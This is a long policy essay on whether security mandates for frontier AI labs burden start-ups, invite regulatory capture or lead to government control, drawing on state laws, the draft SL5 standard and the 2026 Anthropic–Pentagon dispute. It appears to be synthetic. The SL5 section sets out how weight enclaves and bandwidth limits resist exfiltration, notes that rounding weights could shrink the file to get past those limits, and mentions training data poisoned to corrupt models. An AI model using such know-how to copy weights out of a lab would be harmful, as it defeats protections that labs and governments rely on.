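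Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for technology services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites' use of these vendors for EU residents fell by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

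Neither result transfers well to frontier labs themselves. The GDPR applied to almost every company that handled Europeans' data, including tiny ones, and it limited what many of them could sell. A security mandate with a revenue threshold would apply to a handful of companies and would not restrict most of their products. A $20 million security cost that begins only once a new lab earns $500 million probably won't deter an investor considering a $1 billion stake in it, though a $400 million cost might.

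The website study applies better to the labs' suppliers. Websites had to worry about what their vendors did with visitors' data, and may have thought large vendors were safer. A lab with a legal duty to protect its weights would have a similar reason to replace a small data-labeling or testing company with a large one. Suppliers could then become more concentrated even if the number of frontier labs didn't change.

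### What the Pentagon expected contractors to pay

CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity program for contractors, is closer in substance because it is meant to keep defense information from foreign spies. The Defense Department published its cost estimates in the Federal Register in October 2024. At Level 2, the middle tier, an outside assessment and the annual confirmations that follow would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. The larger company would pay only about an eighth more, as critics of regulation would expect.

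Audit costs are close to fixed, but engineering costs depend much more on a company's size, because a larger company has more machines, staff and buildings to protect. Level 3, the top tier, adds 24 requirements meant to resist skilled state-backed hackers. The department expected them to cost a small company $2.7 million to set up and about $490,000 a year to maintain, compared with $21.1 million and $4.1 million a year for a larger one.

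The setup cost for a larger contractor is close to the hypothetical $20 million, though a company would pay most of it only once. These figures are forecasts by the department that wanted the program, not records of what contractors spent. They also leave out the cost of the basic security requirements, which the department assumed contractors already met. Since RAND treats CMMC's top tier as only one part of SL3, the estimates are a poor guide to the cost of SL4, which would require defenses that few companies of any size have built.

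### Which companies the state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois place their main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's legislature originally passed a bill with a threshold of $100 million in training spending instead of the revenue threshold. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought the state into line with California, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois adopted the same scope and definitions and added audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Matching definitions lower the fixed cost of compliance a little, because a lab can reuse most of its paperwork across states.

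The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and is friendlier to them than much of the writing from other free-market think tanks. In it, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, as of October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models had passed the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to follow soon. The $500 million revenue threshold excludes none of the best-known labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all earn far more than that. So does SpaceX, which owns xAI, and California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, counts the revenue of affiliated companies together.

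A developer that passes only the computing threshold has lighter duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explained that in California such a developer must still publish a report on each new frontier model, covering such things as the model's intended uses and restrictions. But only large developers must publish a framework explaining how they secure unreleased weights.

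This leaves a gap in a law against theft, because a spy cares about what a company's model can do, and revenue measures what the company can afford. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product for sale. If a lab like that trained a leading model in private, the state laws would treat it as a small company.

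The policy framework Anthropic published in June (Anthropic, 2026) would close most of this gap. It would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A rich lab with no customers would have to meet the same standard as OpenAI, including a security program and regular tests of its defenses. A start-up below both dollar thresholds would remain exempt.

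Andreessen Horowitz would prefer thresholds based only on revenue. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that training costs are hard to assign now that developers build on each other's models. DeepSeek, for example, made a small model by training one of Meta's open models on reasoning produced by DeepSeek's own model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that all of the two companies' research behind the model cost closer to $1 billion. Under a law with a $100 million training-cost threshold, lawyers could argue for either number.

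Their criticism of cost thresholds is convincing, but the revenue figures they suggest are too high for a security mandate. They mention cutoffs of $550 billion, from an antitrust bill, and $100 billion, proposed in Texas, and they reject a Colorado proposal of $5 million as too low. OpenAI and Anthropic both earned far less than $100 billion in 2025, so the Texas cutoff would have exempted two of the labs whose weights a foreign state would most want to steal.

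### How an exemption can shrink

A threshold set in computing operations becomes cheaper to cross as chips improve. *What counts as an AI startup*, from a16z, says, "If you pass a law today with any number, it's just a time bomb." A leading chip of 2024 performed roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. At a rental price of $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million. Many start-ups can already afford the first sum, and they will be able to afford the second if prices keep falling.

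Regulators may also want to lower the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold in 2025, even though government tests found them much easier to hijack than similar American ones. Better training methods could put even more capable models below it. From 2027, California's technology department must report every year on whether the thresholds are still appropriate, which could lead legislators to raise or lower them.

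David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, applied this argument to a draft federal bill in October 2026. He said that Anthropic had written the bill and that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

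Whether he is right depends on the financial tests. With only a computing threshold, the bill would eventually have the effect he predicted. If it kept both tests from Anthropic's June framework, most start-ups would stay exempt however cheap computing became. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it does not exempt developers with low revenue from the security duty that follows.

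Start-ups can also take on security obligations through their customers. Anthropic's framework would require outside evaluators, and anyone else with privileged access to a covered model, to maintain security that matches the sensitivity of that access. The Pentagon similarly requires subcontractors that handle protected information to follow CMMC. A ten-person testing firm that trains no models and earns a few million dollars could therefore face a large security bill.

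That cost is hard to avoid if the aim is to prevent theft. The hackers who stole from the data supplier Mercor didn't need to break into the labs it served, and a spy could steal model weights the same way if a small contractor had a copy. A better way to protect small suppliers would be to keep the weights on the lab's own servers and let contractors work there. The lab would then pay for the security, and a start-up could compete for the work without building its own secure storage.

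### SB 1047 and the lobbying record

If security rules mainly served the largest labs, those labs should have welcomed SB 1047, the California bill that came closest to imposing a security mandate. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, with a lower threshold of $10 million for companies that substantially retrained an existing covered model, and it had no revenue threshold. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to adopt "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" suited to the risks, including the risk from state-grade hackers. The clause was broad but more specific about the attacker than the duty in Europe's AI Act.

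OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. OpenAI argued in an August 2024 letter that the federal government should handle national security risks from AI and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill. Most of the large developers therefore took the same side as Andreessen Horowitz.

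The venture firm objected more to other parts of the bill than to the security clause. It argued that start-ups would soon reach the thresholds, and that developers would stop publishing weights if they could be held responsible for what strangers did with them. Legislators narrowed the bill in response to such complaints. In the final version, the security duty covered modified copies of a model only if the developer controlled them, so Meta would not have had to guard a copy of its model on somebody else's computer. But the bill also required developers to protect against unsafe modifications of the original model, which they cannot do once people have downloaded the weights.

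Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. This objection conflicts with the one from venture investors, because a law that covers every risky model will burden some start-ups.

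The episode is good evidence against the simplest version of the regulatory capture argument, in which big labs ask for strict rules and get them. OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023, but the company opposed a specific bill 15 months later. The request could have been insincere, or OpenAI could have wanted federal rules and disliked this state bill. Either way, Andreessen was too quick to assume from general support for regulation that large companies would get rules that protected them.

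Capture can also mean weak rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly that AI companies would prevent regulation, weaken it or steer it toward some goals at the expense of others. Events in California fit that concern fairly well. A year after the veto, the state passed SB 53, which lets each large developer decide how strongly to protect its model weights. The influence of large labs may have left the public with too little security without shutting out any start-ups.

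### The charge against Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic became the main target of the charge of regulatory capture. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that Sacks was making the charge on his podcast in August. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder.

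The dispute sharpened on November 30, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a limit on how fast AI systems can be used to build their successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture" in a reply quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He described its requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially when they sell a single family of models, and wrote that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

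His point about custom models is stronger for safety testing than for security. A company with 50 models might have to pay for 50 risk assessments, but it could keep all 50 on the same protected servers. Foreign spies are also unlikely to want most of them. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, as VandeHei and Allen noted. That is a reason to test small models or restrict their release, but it has little to do with theft.

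Anthropic's June framework offers one answer to the fixed-cost argument, because its revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups. Parts of Amodei's November plan also conflict with what a company seeking protection would normally want, which is a single federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness even when they comply with the law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with both positions, although he thinks Anthropic's safety practices are still badly inadequate.

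Anthropic may still be acting out of self-interest. It already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Companies can gain from a rule that raises their own costs if it raises their competitors' costs more. Anthropic would have much less of an advantage under a security rule, because outside reviews put it at or just below SL3, about level with OpenAI. A binding requirement to reach SL4 would be expensive for both.

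But Anthropic hasn't proposed that requirement. Its June framework asks for a security program that is "scaled to the consequences of compromise" and doesn't name a level on RAND's scale. A lab would describe the program in general terms to the public, and an agency could demand the details. The wording leaves a lot to negotiate, which favors incumbents by Yandle's reasoning.

### Open-weight models

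Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described industry leaders in August as divided over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. This division matters more to start-ups than audit fees do. A company that builds on an open-weight model can modify it freely and run it on its own machines, and no supplier can raise the price or cut it off. If a mandate required every developer of a powerful model to keep the weights secret, that company would have to rent a closed model from one of a few incumbents. Exempting developers below a revenue threshold wouldn't help it, because the models start-ups build on often come from large companies such as Meta and Alibaba.

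Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made the question urgent, since a start-up could now download a Chinese model only months behind the best American ones. Both Dell and the much smaller Perplexity signed that year's statement in favour of open-source AI, so the conflict isn't simply between large and small companies.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit if open ones were scarce, but the developer obligations in its June framework neither ban open-weight models nor mention them. The framework treats only the "unauthorized" removal of weights as a safety incident, so a developer could publish its own model's weights without having to report an incident. Other provisions fit open models badly, including the security program and an agency's power, in extreme cases, to make a developer restrict access to a model already in use.

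If Congress exempted published weights from the security duty, start-ups would keep their open models and closed labs would bear the cost. A cost of $20 million a year would hardly affect whether a large lab published its weights, but at $400 million, publishing would start to look cheaper than complying. A lab that depends on subscriptions would lose too much revenue by publishing, but a company that makes its money from advertising, chips or cloud computing might not.

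## Whether state theft can be prevented, and what that costs in research speed

A mandate strict enough to burden start-ups might be justified if it kept the weights safe. Andreessen, Horowitz and Zuckerberg doubt that any security would, because they expect a determined state to steal them whatever a lab does. Other critics think strong security is possible but would slow American research so much that the United States would lose the lead it was trying to protect. Both claims are most plausible for SL5, the level meant to stop a state's top-priority operations.

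### What SL5 would demand

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of a detailed standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit. Contributors included OpenAI's chief of security and Anthropic's deputy chief, though neither necessarily endorses the result. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it doesn't ask them to work this way today.

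Under the draft, a lab keeps its most sensitive research on a network with no connection to the outside world. The most valuable weights stay in "weight enclaves" within that network, each inside a single building. The lab trains models, runs them and studies their internal workings in these enclaves. Nobody may write code interactively in an enclave, so programmers have to test and digitally sign every program before it goes in.

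Hardware also limits how fast data can leave. Suppose a model's weights take up 4 terabytes and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second. Copying them out would take about 15 months, even if the thief used the whole connection and nobody noticed. The same connection could carry roughly 19,000 words of answers a second, more than a company's researchers could read. A thief could shrink the file by rounding the weights, so the limit would need some margin.

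The limit works only if a model's answers take up much less space than its weights. A public service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out about 4 terabytes of text, as much as the whole model. The draft avoids this problem by banning outside connections, so a lab couldn't sell online access to a model it protected at SL5. The task force mainly has in mind a lab close to automating AI research, when a model may be worth more doing research inside the company than serving customers. But a lab that needs subscriptions to pay for its next model would find it hard to give them up.

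The rules for buildings and staff come from the facilities where intelligence agencies handle secrets. Rooms would have radio shielding, no wireless devices and generally no windows. Two people with the highest level of vetting would have to be present at all times, and they would escort everyone else. The company would do the vetting itself, and the draft leaves open whether a private company can do it well enough.

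Labs would also need better chips. The draft calls for processors that resist tampering and keep weights encrypted except during computation, even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's processor for this protection, and commercial designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks. Chipmakers take years to add such features, so a lab couldn't get these chips quickly in an emergency.

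Two other requirements could slow research more directly. One would hold outside training data and code in a staging area for screening, because they might contain material designed to corrupt an AI model, though the draft says no current screening method is good enough against sophisticated attackers. The other forbids network links between enclaves in different buildings, so large transfers would have to go on encrypted drives. A training run spread over several data centers might have to exchange updates by drive once a day, or might be impossible.

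### How far labs have to go

Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in February 2024 that most labs were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. In his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he called SL5 extremely difficult but thought it needed no new fundamental science. Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the task force, estimated in the talk *Security* that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The security reviews described in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. These are rough judgments by different people, but they suggest that labs have gained at most one level in almost three years and still have two to go before SL5.

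The cost estimates are even rougher. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wrote that no existing facility could make full use of a frontier model and also defend it against a top-priority state operation. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo put the cost of full-scale secure facilities in the tens of billions of dollars. But the largest ordinary AI data centers already cost that much, so the figure doesn't show how much would go to security.

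Some of the necessary tools don't yet exist in a usable form. Secure hardware to protect AI systems during use ranked fourth among the priorities of the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted, and a tamper-proof module for model weights ranked eighth.

Nevo argues that developing these tools wouldn't slow AI research, because a lab could leave them unused until it had a model important enough to protect. A law that required labs to prepare for SL5 would therefore mostly cost them money, unless it also required them to operate at SL5, which would slow their research.

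### Brundage's reply to the "security doomers"

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, half-jokingly uses "security doomers" for people who think labs can't stop sophisticated states from stealing AI systems, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), he agrees with them on several points. Attackers need to succeed only once, and they have breached even well-guarded targets, including Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Leading labs are at most a few months ahead of their closest competitors, so none could accept a measure that halved its research speed. Requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many of the foreign researchers the American lead depends on.

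Brundage would concentrate protection on the weights of the most important models and give up on protecting most research secrets. Weights are unusually well suited to protection because the files are huge and almost nobody, even among a lab's researchers, needs direct access to them. People can send questions to a model and receive answers through a narrow, closely watched channel. The task force's draft later based its enclaves on the same idea.

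Brundage points out that people have combined strong security with wide use before. Companies guard the secret keys that underpin internet encryption, some of which are worth billions of dollars to a thief, while billions of people rely on those keys every day. Governments have also kept nuclear weapons ready for use while keeping them from terrorists.

These comparisons are encouraging, but they make the labs' position look better than it is. The most valuable encryption keys are tiny and can be kept in a vault and used rarely, while a lab's weights may run on thousands of chips around the clock. A government would also notice a missing warhead, whereas a lab may never notice that someone has copied a file. The task force's draft is better evidence that labs could protect weights, because it explains how, but it leaves serious problems unsolved.

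Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than building an equivalent one, which doesn't require perfect security. RAND's top grade of attacker spends up to $1 billion on an operation, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions to train. A lab that only such an attacker could rob would therefore come close to meeting this test. But a Chinese lab that can't get enough chips can't spend the money on training instead. American export controls make stealing weights more attractive, because running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training a new one.

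Even a state that will eventually succeed has to choose its targets. Ladish said that advanced hackers often rely on software flaws that the software's makers haven't discovered. Using such a flaw can reveal it, and once the makers fix it, finding a replacement can cost millions of dollars. Leading cyber powers run SL4-grade operations routinely but, by RAND's estimate, only a handful of SL5-grade ones. If a lab moved from SL3 to SL4, stealing its weights would no longer be routine. China might well choose a leading AI lab for one of its few top-priority operations, but it would have trouble stealing from every lab at once.

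Some people who have done high-security work think this is too optimistic. They argue that security strong enough to hold off a top-priority operation for two years would effectively shut a lab down, and that a competitor without it would take the lab's place at the frontier. They expect companies to reject the necessary isolation, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. They think it would be better to prepare for the consequences of theft.

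This objection is persuasive for a lab that depends on selling its best model online, since the SL5 draft would forbid that. It is weaker for a lab that protects one unreleased model to the SL5 standard, and weaker still as an objection to SL4. The warning about substitutes still matters for lawmakers, because a statute that required SL5 before the tools existed might produce little more than paperwork.

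### Why ideas are harder to protect

Brundage would not try to protect most research secrets because they leak so easily, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2025 agreed that such secrets are hard to protect. The resulting report lists 44 ways to steal them, including six with no direct counterpart in RAND's work on model weights. A spy might read a screen over someone's shoulder, get a researcher talking at a conference or approach a former employee. Limiting outgoing data doesn't help against any of these, and the experts rated some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs.

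The main defense is to divide research into compartments, so that no single leak reveals everything. RAND defines five security levels for research secrets. At the second, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third adds formal compartments with code names and access lists. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and employees must report certain relationships, take mandatory vacations so that colleagues can notice irregularities, and work remotely only from approved places. The fifth bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, ends remote work, restricts travel, and may require staff to live on site.

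These rules hinder researchers much more than locking up the weights does. Someone designing a new model may need to know what another team has learned about training data, and an outsider to a project may spot a mistake its members missed, but compartments prevent both. Thiergart told policymakers that the extreme compartments typical of government programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI labs. Aschenbrenner considers protecting research secrets even more urgent than protecting weights, so his priorities would require the most disruptive kind of security.

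AI tools make compartments harder to maintain. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code could reveal one team's secrets to another. RAND's fourth level bans assistants that run outside the lab. A lab could use its own model instead, but it would have to control what the model can read for each user.

The RAND experts on both sides of the dispute over these measures generally accepted that strong protection would be expensive and that it would be necessary against a capable state. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues didn't try to measure the damage from any particular theft, but they note that some ideas give a lab an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Isolating a team for six months makes little sense if a rival will have the idea it is protecting in six weeks.

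### How much there is to steal

A stolen model is worth less if the thief could get something almost as good legally, or at least without breaking in. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, said the practice had significantly reduced the time and money those companies needed. SL5 would stop distillation only by taking the model off the market.

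Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate how much distillation can do. He noted that DeepSeek's R1 was still weaker than OpenAI's best model, even if DeepSeek had trained it partly on OpenAI's outputs. He also expected some attackers to want the original weights anyway.

Open-weight models are an even easier alternative. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap was about equal to the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI, its American counterpart, rated GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, about level overall with a closed model from the previous December. Epoch AI's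 *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months as of October.

A reasonable current estimate is therefore four to seven months, but it could be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. Developers can train their models toward public questions, sometimes unintentionally. All these comparisons also leave out labs' unreleased models.

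The American lead of several months already reflects whatever Chinese companies have gained from distillation and any unnoticed thefts. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, is one of the six companies the American agencies accused. The remaining gap is some evidence against Andreessen's assumption that China downloads American labs' work every night, because Chinese companies with the latest weights should have been able to release models nearly level with the American ones. It doesn't rule out theft by a spy agency that doesn't share what it steals with companies.

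When free models catch up quickly, secrecy is less valuable, but security is also easier because a lab has to protect each model only while it is ahead. If a thief needs a year to copy a model and an equally good one will be free to download in seven months, the theft isn't worth much. A short lead doesn't make it easier to protect against a spy who stays inside the network and takes every new model as the lab finishes it.

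Thiergart gives a different reason to protect the labs even if China catches up. Two evenly matched rivals whose AI systems are beginning to automate research would each gain a lot by sabotaging the other. Many of the barriers that prevent the theft of model weights also keep saboteurs out. An open model can't replace this protection, since a country can lose months of work to sabotage and fall behind even if nobody steals its weights.

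### Friction against theft

Security helps preserve the American lead only if it saves more months by preventing theft than it loses by slowing research. Suppose new measures slow a lab's research by 10 percent for a year while its foreign rival keeps its pace. The lab loses 1.2 months of its lead. Suppose also that a stolen model would put the rival seven months further ahead than its best alternative would, and that the measures reduce the chance of theft that year from 22 to 7 percent, as in the earlier invented example. They save 15 percent of seven months, or just over one month on average, so the lab would keep slightly more of its lead by accepting the risk.

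Security protects the lead when 12*s* is less than *d* × *G*, where *s* is the fraction by which security slows research, *d* is the reduction in the yearly chance of theft, and *G* is the number of months a theft would gain the rival. The table shows the largest slowdown worth accepting.

| Months a stolen model would gain the rival | If the chance of theft falls by 15 percentage points | If it falls by 40 percentage points |
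|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 13% |
| 7 | 9% | 23% |
| 12 | 15% | 40% |

On these assumptions, critics are right to reject measures that halve research speed, which fail in every case. Measures that slow research by only a few percent pass in every case, and they probably include much of what SL3 adds to SL2. The decision is harder for SL4 and SL5, which could slow research far more but also do the most to stop theft by a state.

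The calculation leaves out factors that could change the answer. It counts only the lead, so it ignores cyberattacks carried out with a stolen model. It also assumes that a theft moves a rival forward only once, although a stolen model that could automate AI research might help the rival gain more ground every month. That would make *G* much larger, and the task force designed SL5 for this situation.

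However, the calculation may overstate how much a rival would gain if American research slowed. A rival that relies heavily on copying American models would have less to copy, so it would slow down too. Opponents of mandates can't easily argue both that China takes everything from American labs and that it would pull ahead if those labs took longer. A rival that mostly makes its own discoveries would keep its pace, but it would also gain less from theft.

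Researchers have measured only part of *G*, the gap between open and closed models already released, and neither of the other two quantities. Estimates of the chance of theft, and of how much any security level would reduce it, are guesses. For the slowdown, Aschenbrenner's 10 percent and Brundage's 50 percent were illustrations, and Ladish's estimate of a third of the budget was about money rather than time.

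The slowdown would be the easiest to measure. A lab could put one research team under SL4 restrictions for a few months and compare its speed in completing experiments with that of a similar team working as usual.

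## Whether government involvement in security leads to government control

Many opponents would object to mandated security even if a lab could reach SL4 without losing much speed and the law spared start-ups the cost. They expect a government that helps guard AI models to end up deciding what companies may build, release or sell. Writing about government reviews of new models, the James Madison Institute warns that a regulatory choke point created with good intentions "will inevitably become a tool of political power for the administration that inherits it." The same fear applies to government involvement in security.

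### From inspection to control

Opponents argue that a duty to keep out foreign spies would require inspectors, security clearances for staff, and standards based on secret intelligence. Labs would then depend on officials who can pass or fail them, and outsiders couldn't check those decisions because the standards would be secret. Officials would eventually use this discretion to get other things they want, such as product changes, better contract terms or political loyalty.

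| Claim | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Security duties require inspectors, clearances and secret standards | Labs can't comply without classified intelligence or cleared staff | Private auditors using published standards find most weaknesses |
| Labs come to depend on officials' discretion | Labs delay or change products at an official's request, without a legal order | Labs refuse requests and suffer no penalty |
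| Officials use their discretion for other ends | Officials punish a lab over something unrelated to security | Officials follow written criteria, and courts overrule them when they don't |

All three claims have to hold for a mandate to lead to control. If each had a 60 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, that would happen about 22 percent of the time. That might still be too great a risk if control were hard to reverse, but it would not justify the word "inevitably".

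Whether a mandate needs secret standards depends on how strict it is. For SL3, a law could rely on published controls and private auditors, as the Pentagon's CMMC program does for ordinary contractors. SL4 and SL5 would be harder to mandate this way, because both the lab and its inspectors would need to know how foreign intelligence agencies attack. If companies can't vet their own staff well enough, the government would have to grant the clearances, and an official who can withdraw a researcher's clearance has some power over whom the lab employs.

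There is already some evidence of dependence, although no American law imposes a strict security standard on labs. In July 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before going ahead with a release, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026). He didn't say what they were. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that by September he was calling the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process."

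A lab may change a model because officials found a real fault in it, so its cooperation doesn't prove that it was afraid. What happens to a lab that refuses, as Anthropic did in early 2026, would reveal more. But by then, Andreessen had been saying for more than a year that officials had told him they wanted to control AI companies.

### Andreessen's account of the 2024 meetings

In the spring of 2024 Andreessen met Biden administration officials to discuss AI. After that year's election he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that they had described a plan for "full government control." By his account, they said the industry would consist of two or three large companies controlled by the government, and that nobody should found an AI start-up because the government wouldn't let it succeed. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, an opinion column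 that found him credible, also quoted him as saying he left and endorsed Trump.

Andreessen gave a similar account to the journalist Bari Weiss. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported that he recalled officials saying "don't fund AI startups." Weiss's publication, The Free Press, disclosed in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* that he and his wife were small early investors in the publication and that he had donated at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump.

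The part of the story most relevant to lab security is about secrecy. In a January 2025 interview quoted by Mind Matters, Andreessen said that when he asked how the government could control AI, an official replied that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same for math or AI if necessary. In Horowitz's version, given in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he argued that restricting AI models amounts to outlawing math, and the official answered, "Yes, we can do that," and pointed to nuclear physics in the 1940s.

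The two founders agree on the substance, so an official probably did say something like this. But in both versions the official described a power the government could use, not a plan to use it. The remark about history was broadly right, since Congress put nuclear weapons research under strict government secrecy in 1946. The official's remarks still give opponents of mandates a legitimate reason to worry, because if the government classified a lab's research secrets, it would also decide who could work on them.

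The claim about two or three companies is less certain. In July 2024, about two months after the meetings, Horowitz gave a milder account of the White House's view. He said officials thought they knew that start-ups wouldn't be important and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models," according to the podcast excerpts in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026). That is a forecast about a very expensive technology, whereas Andreessen later described a threat to stop start-ups from succeeding. The two founders were explaining their support for Trump in July, so they had every reason to mention such a threat if they had heard one. But the officials also write the rules, so their forecast could have sounded like a threat.

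Altman rejected Andreessen's account on Weiss's podcast. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He had attended meetings with officials and other AI companies, but said nobody there had proposed limiting AI to a few companies that would do as the government said. He also doubted the administration was competent enough to carry out such a plan. His denial covers the meetings he attended, not Andreessen's, and OpenAI would presumably have been one of the favored companies.

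Former Biden officials gave their side of the meeting in September 2026, according to *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026). They had waited more than two years and had reputations to protect, just as Andreessen had an endorsement to justify.

The administration's public position was quite different from the one Andreessen described. In January 2024 the White House (2024) held a listening session on competition in AI, attended by officials from the National Security Council, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and said it was committed to promoting competition across the government. No public measure from that period limited AI to two or three companies, though what officials said in private could have been different.

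Andreessen's story returned to the news on March 1, 2026, when David Sacks replied "True" to a video of him telling it. Sacks added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. His endorsement adds little evidence because he hadn't served in the Biden administration. It also came two days after his own administration moved to blacklist Anthropic.

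### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, it turned down an agreement with the Pentagon, and the Trump administration said it was labeling the company a "supply chain risk." Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified military networks. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had obtained the same restrictions in a different way.

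The Pentagon's response went beyond choosing another supplier. Its head, Pete Hegseth, announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's senior official for research and engineering, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex."

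Anthropic's dispute with the government is better evidence for opponents of mandates than the 2024 meetings, because it happened in public. The dispute was about how the military could use the models, not whether spies could steal them, yet the government responded with a security label that could cost Anthropic business with other companies. If Congress had given the same officials the power to pass or fail Anthropic's defenses, they would have had another way to pressure the company.

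On the contract itself, the Pentagon can reasonably reply that any customer can refuse a supplier's terms, and that a military can't rely on a product whose maker might object to a mission. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic's other customers should have to choose between the company and the Pentagon.

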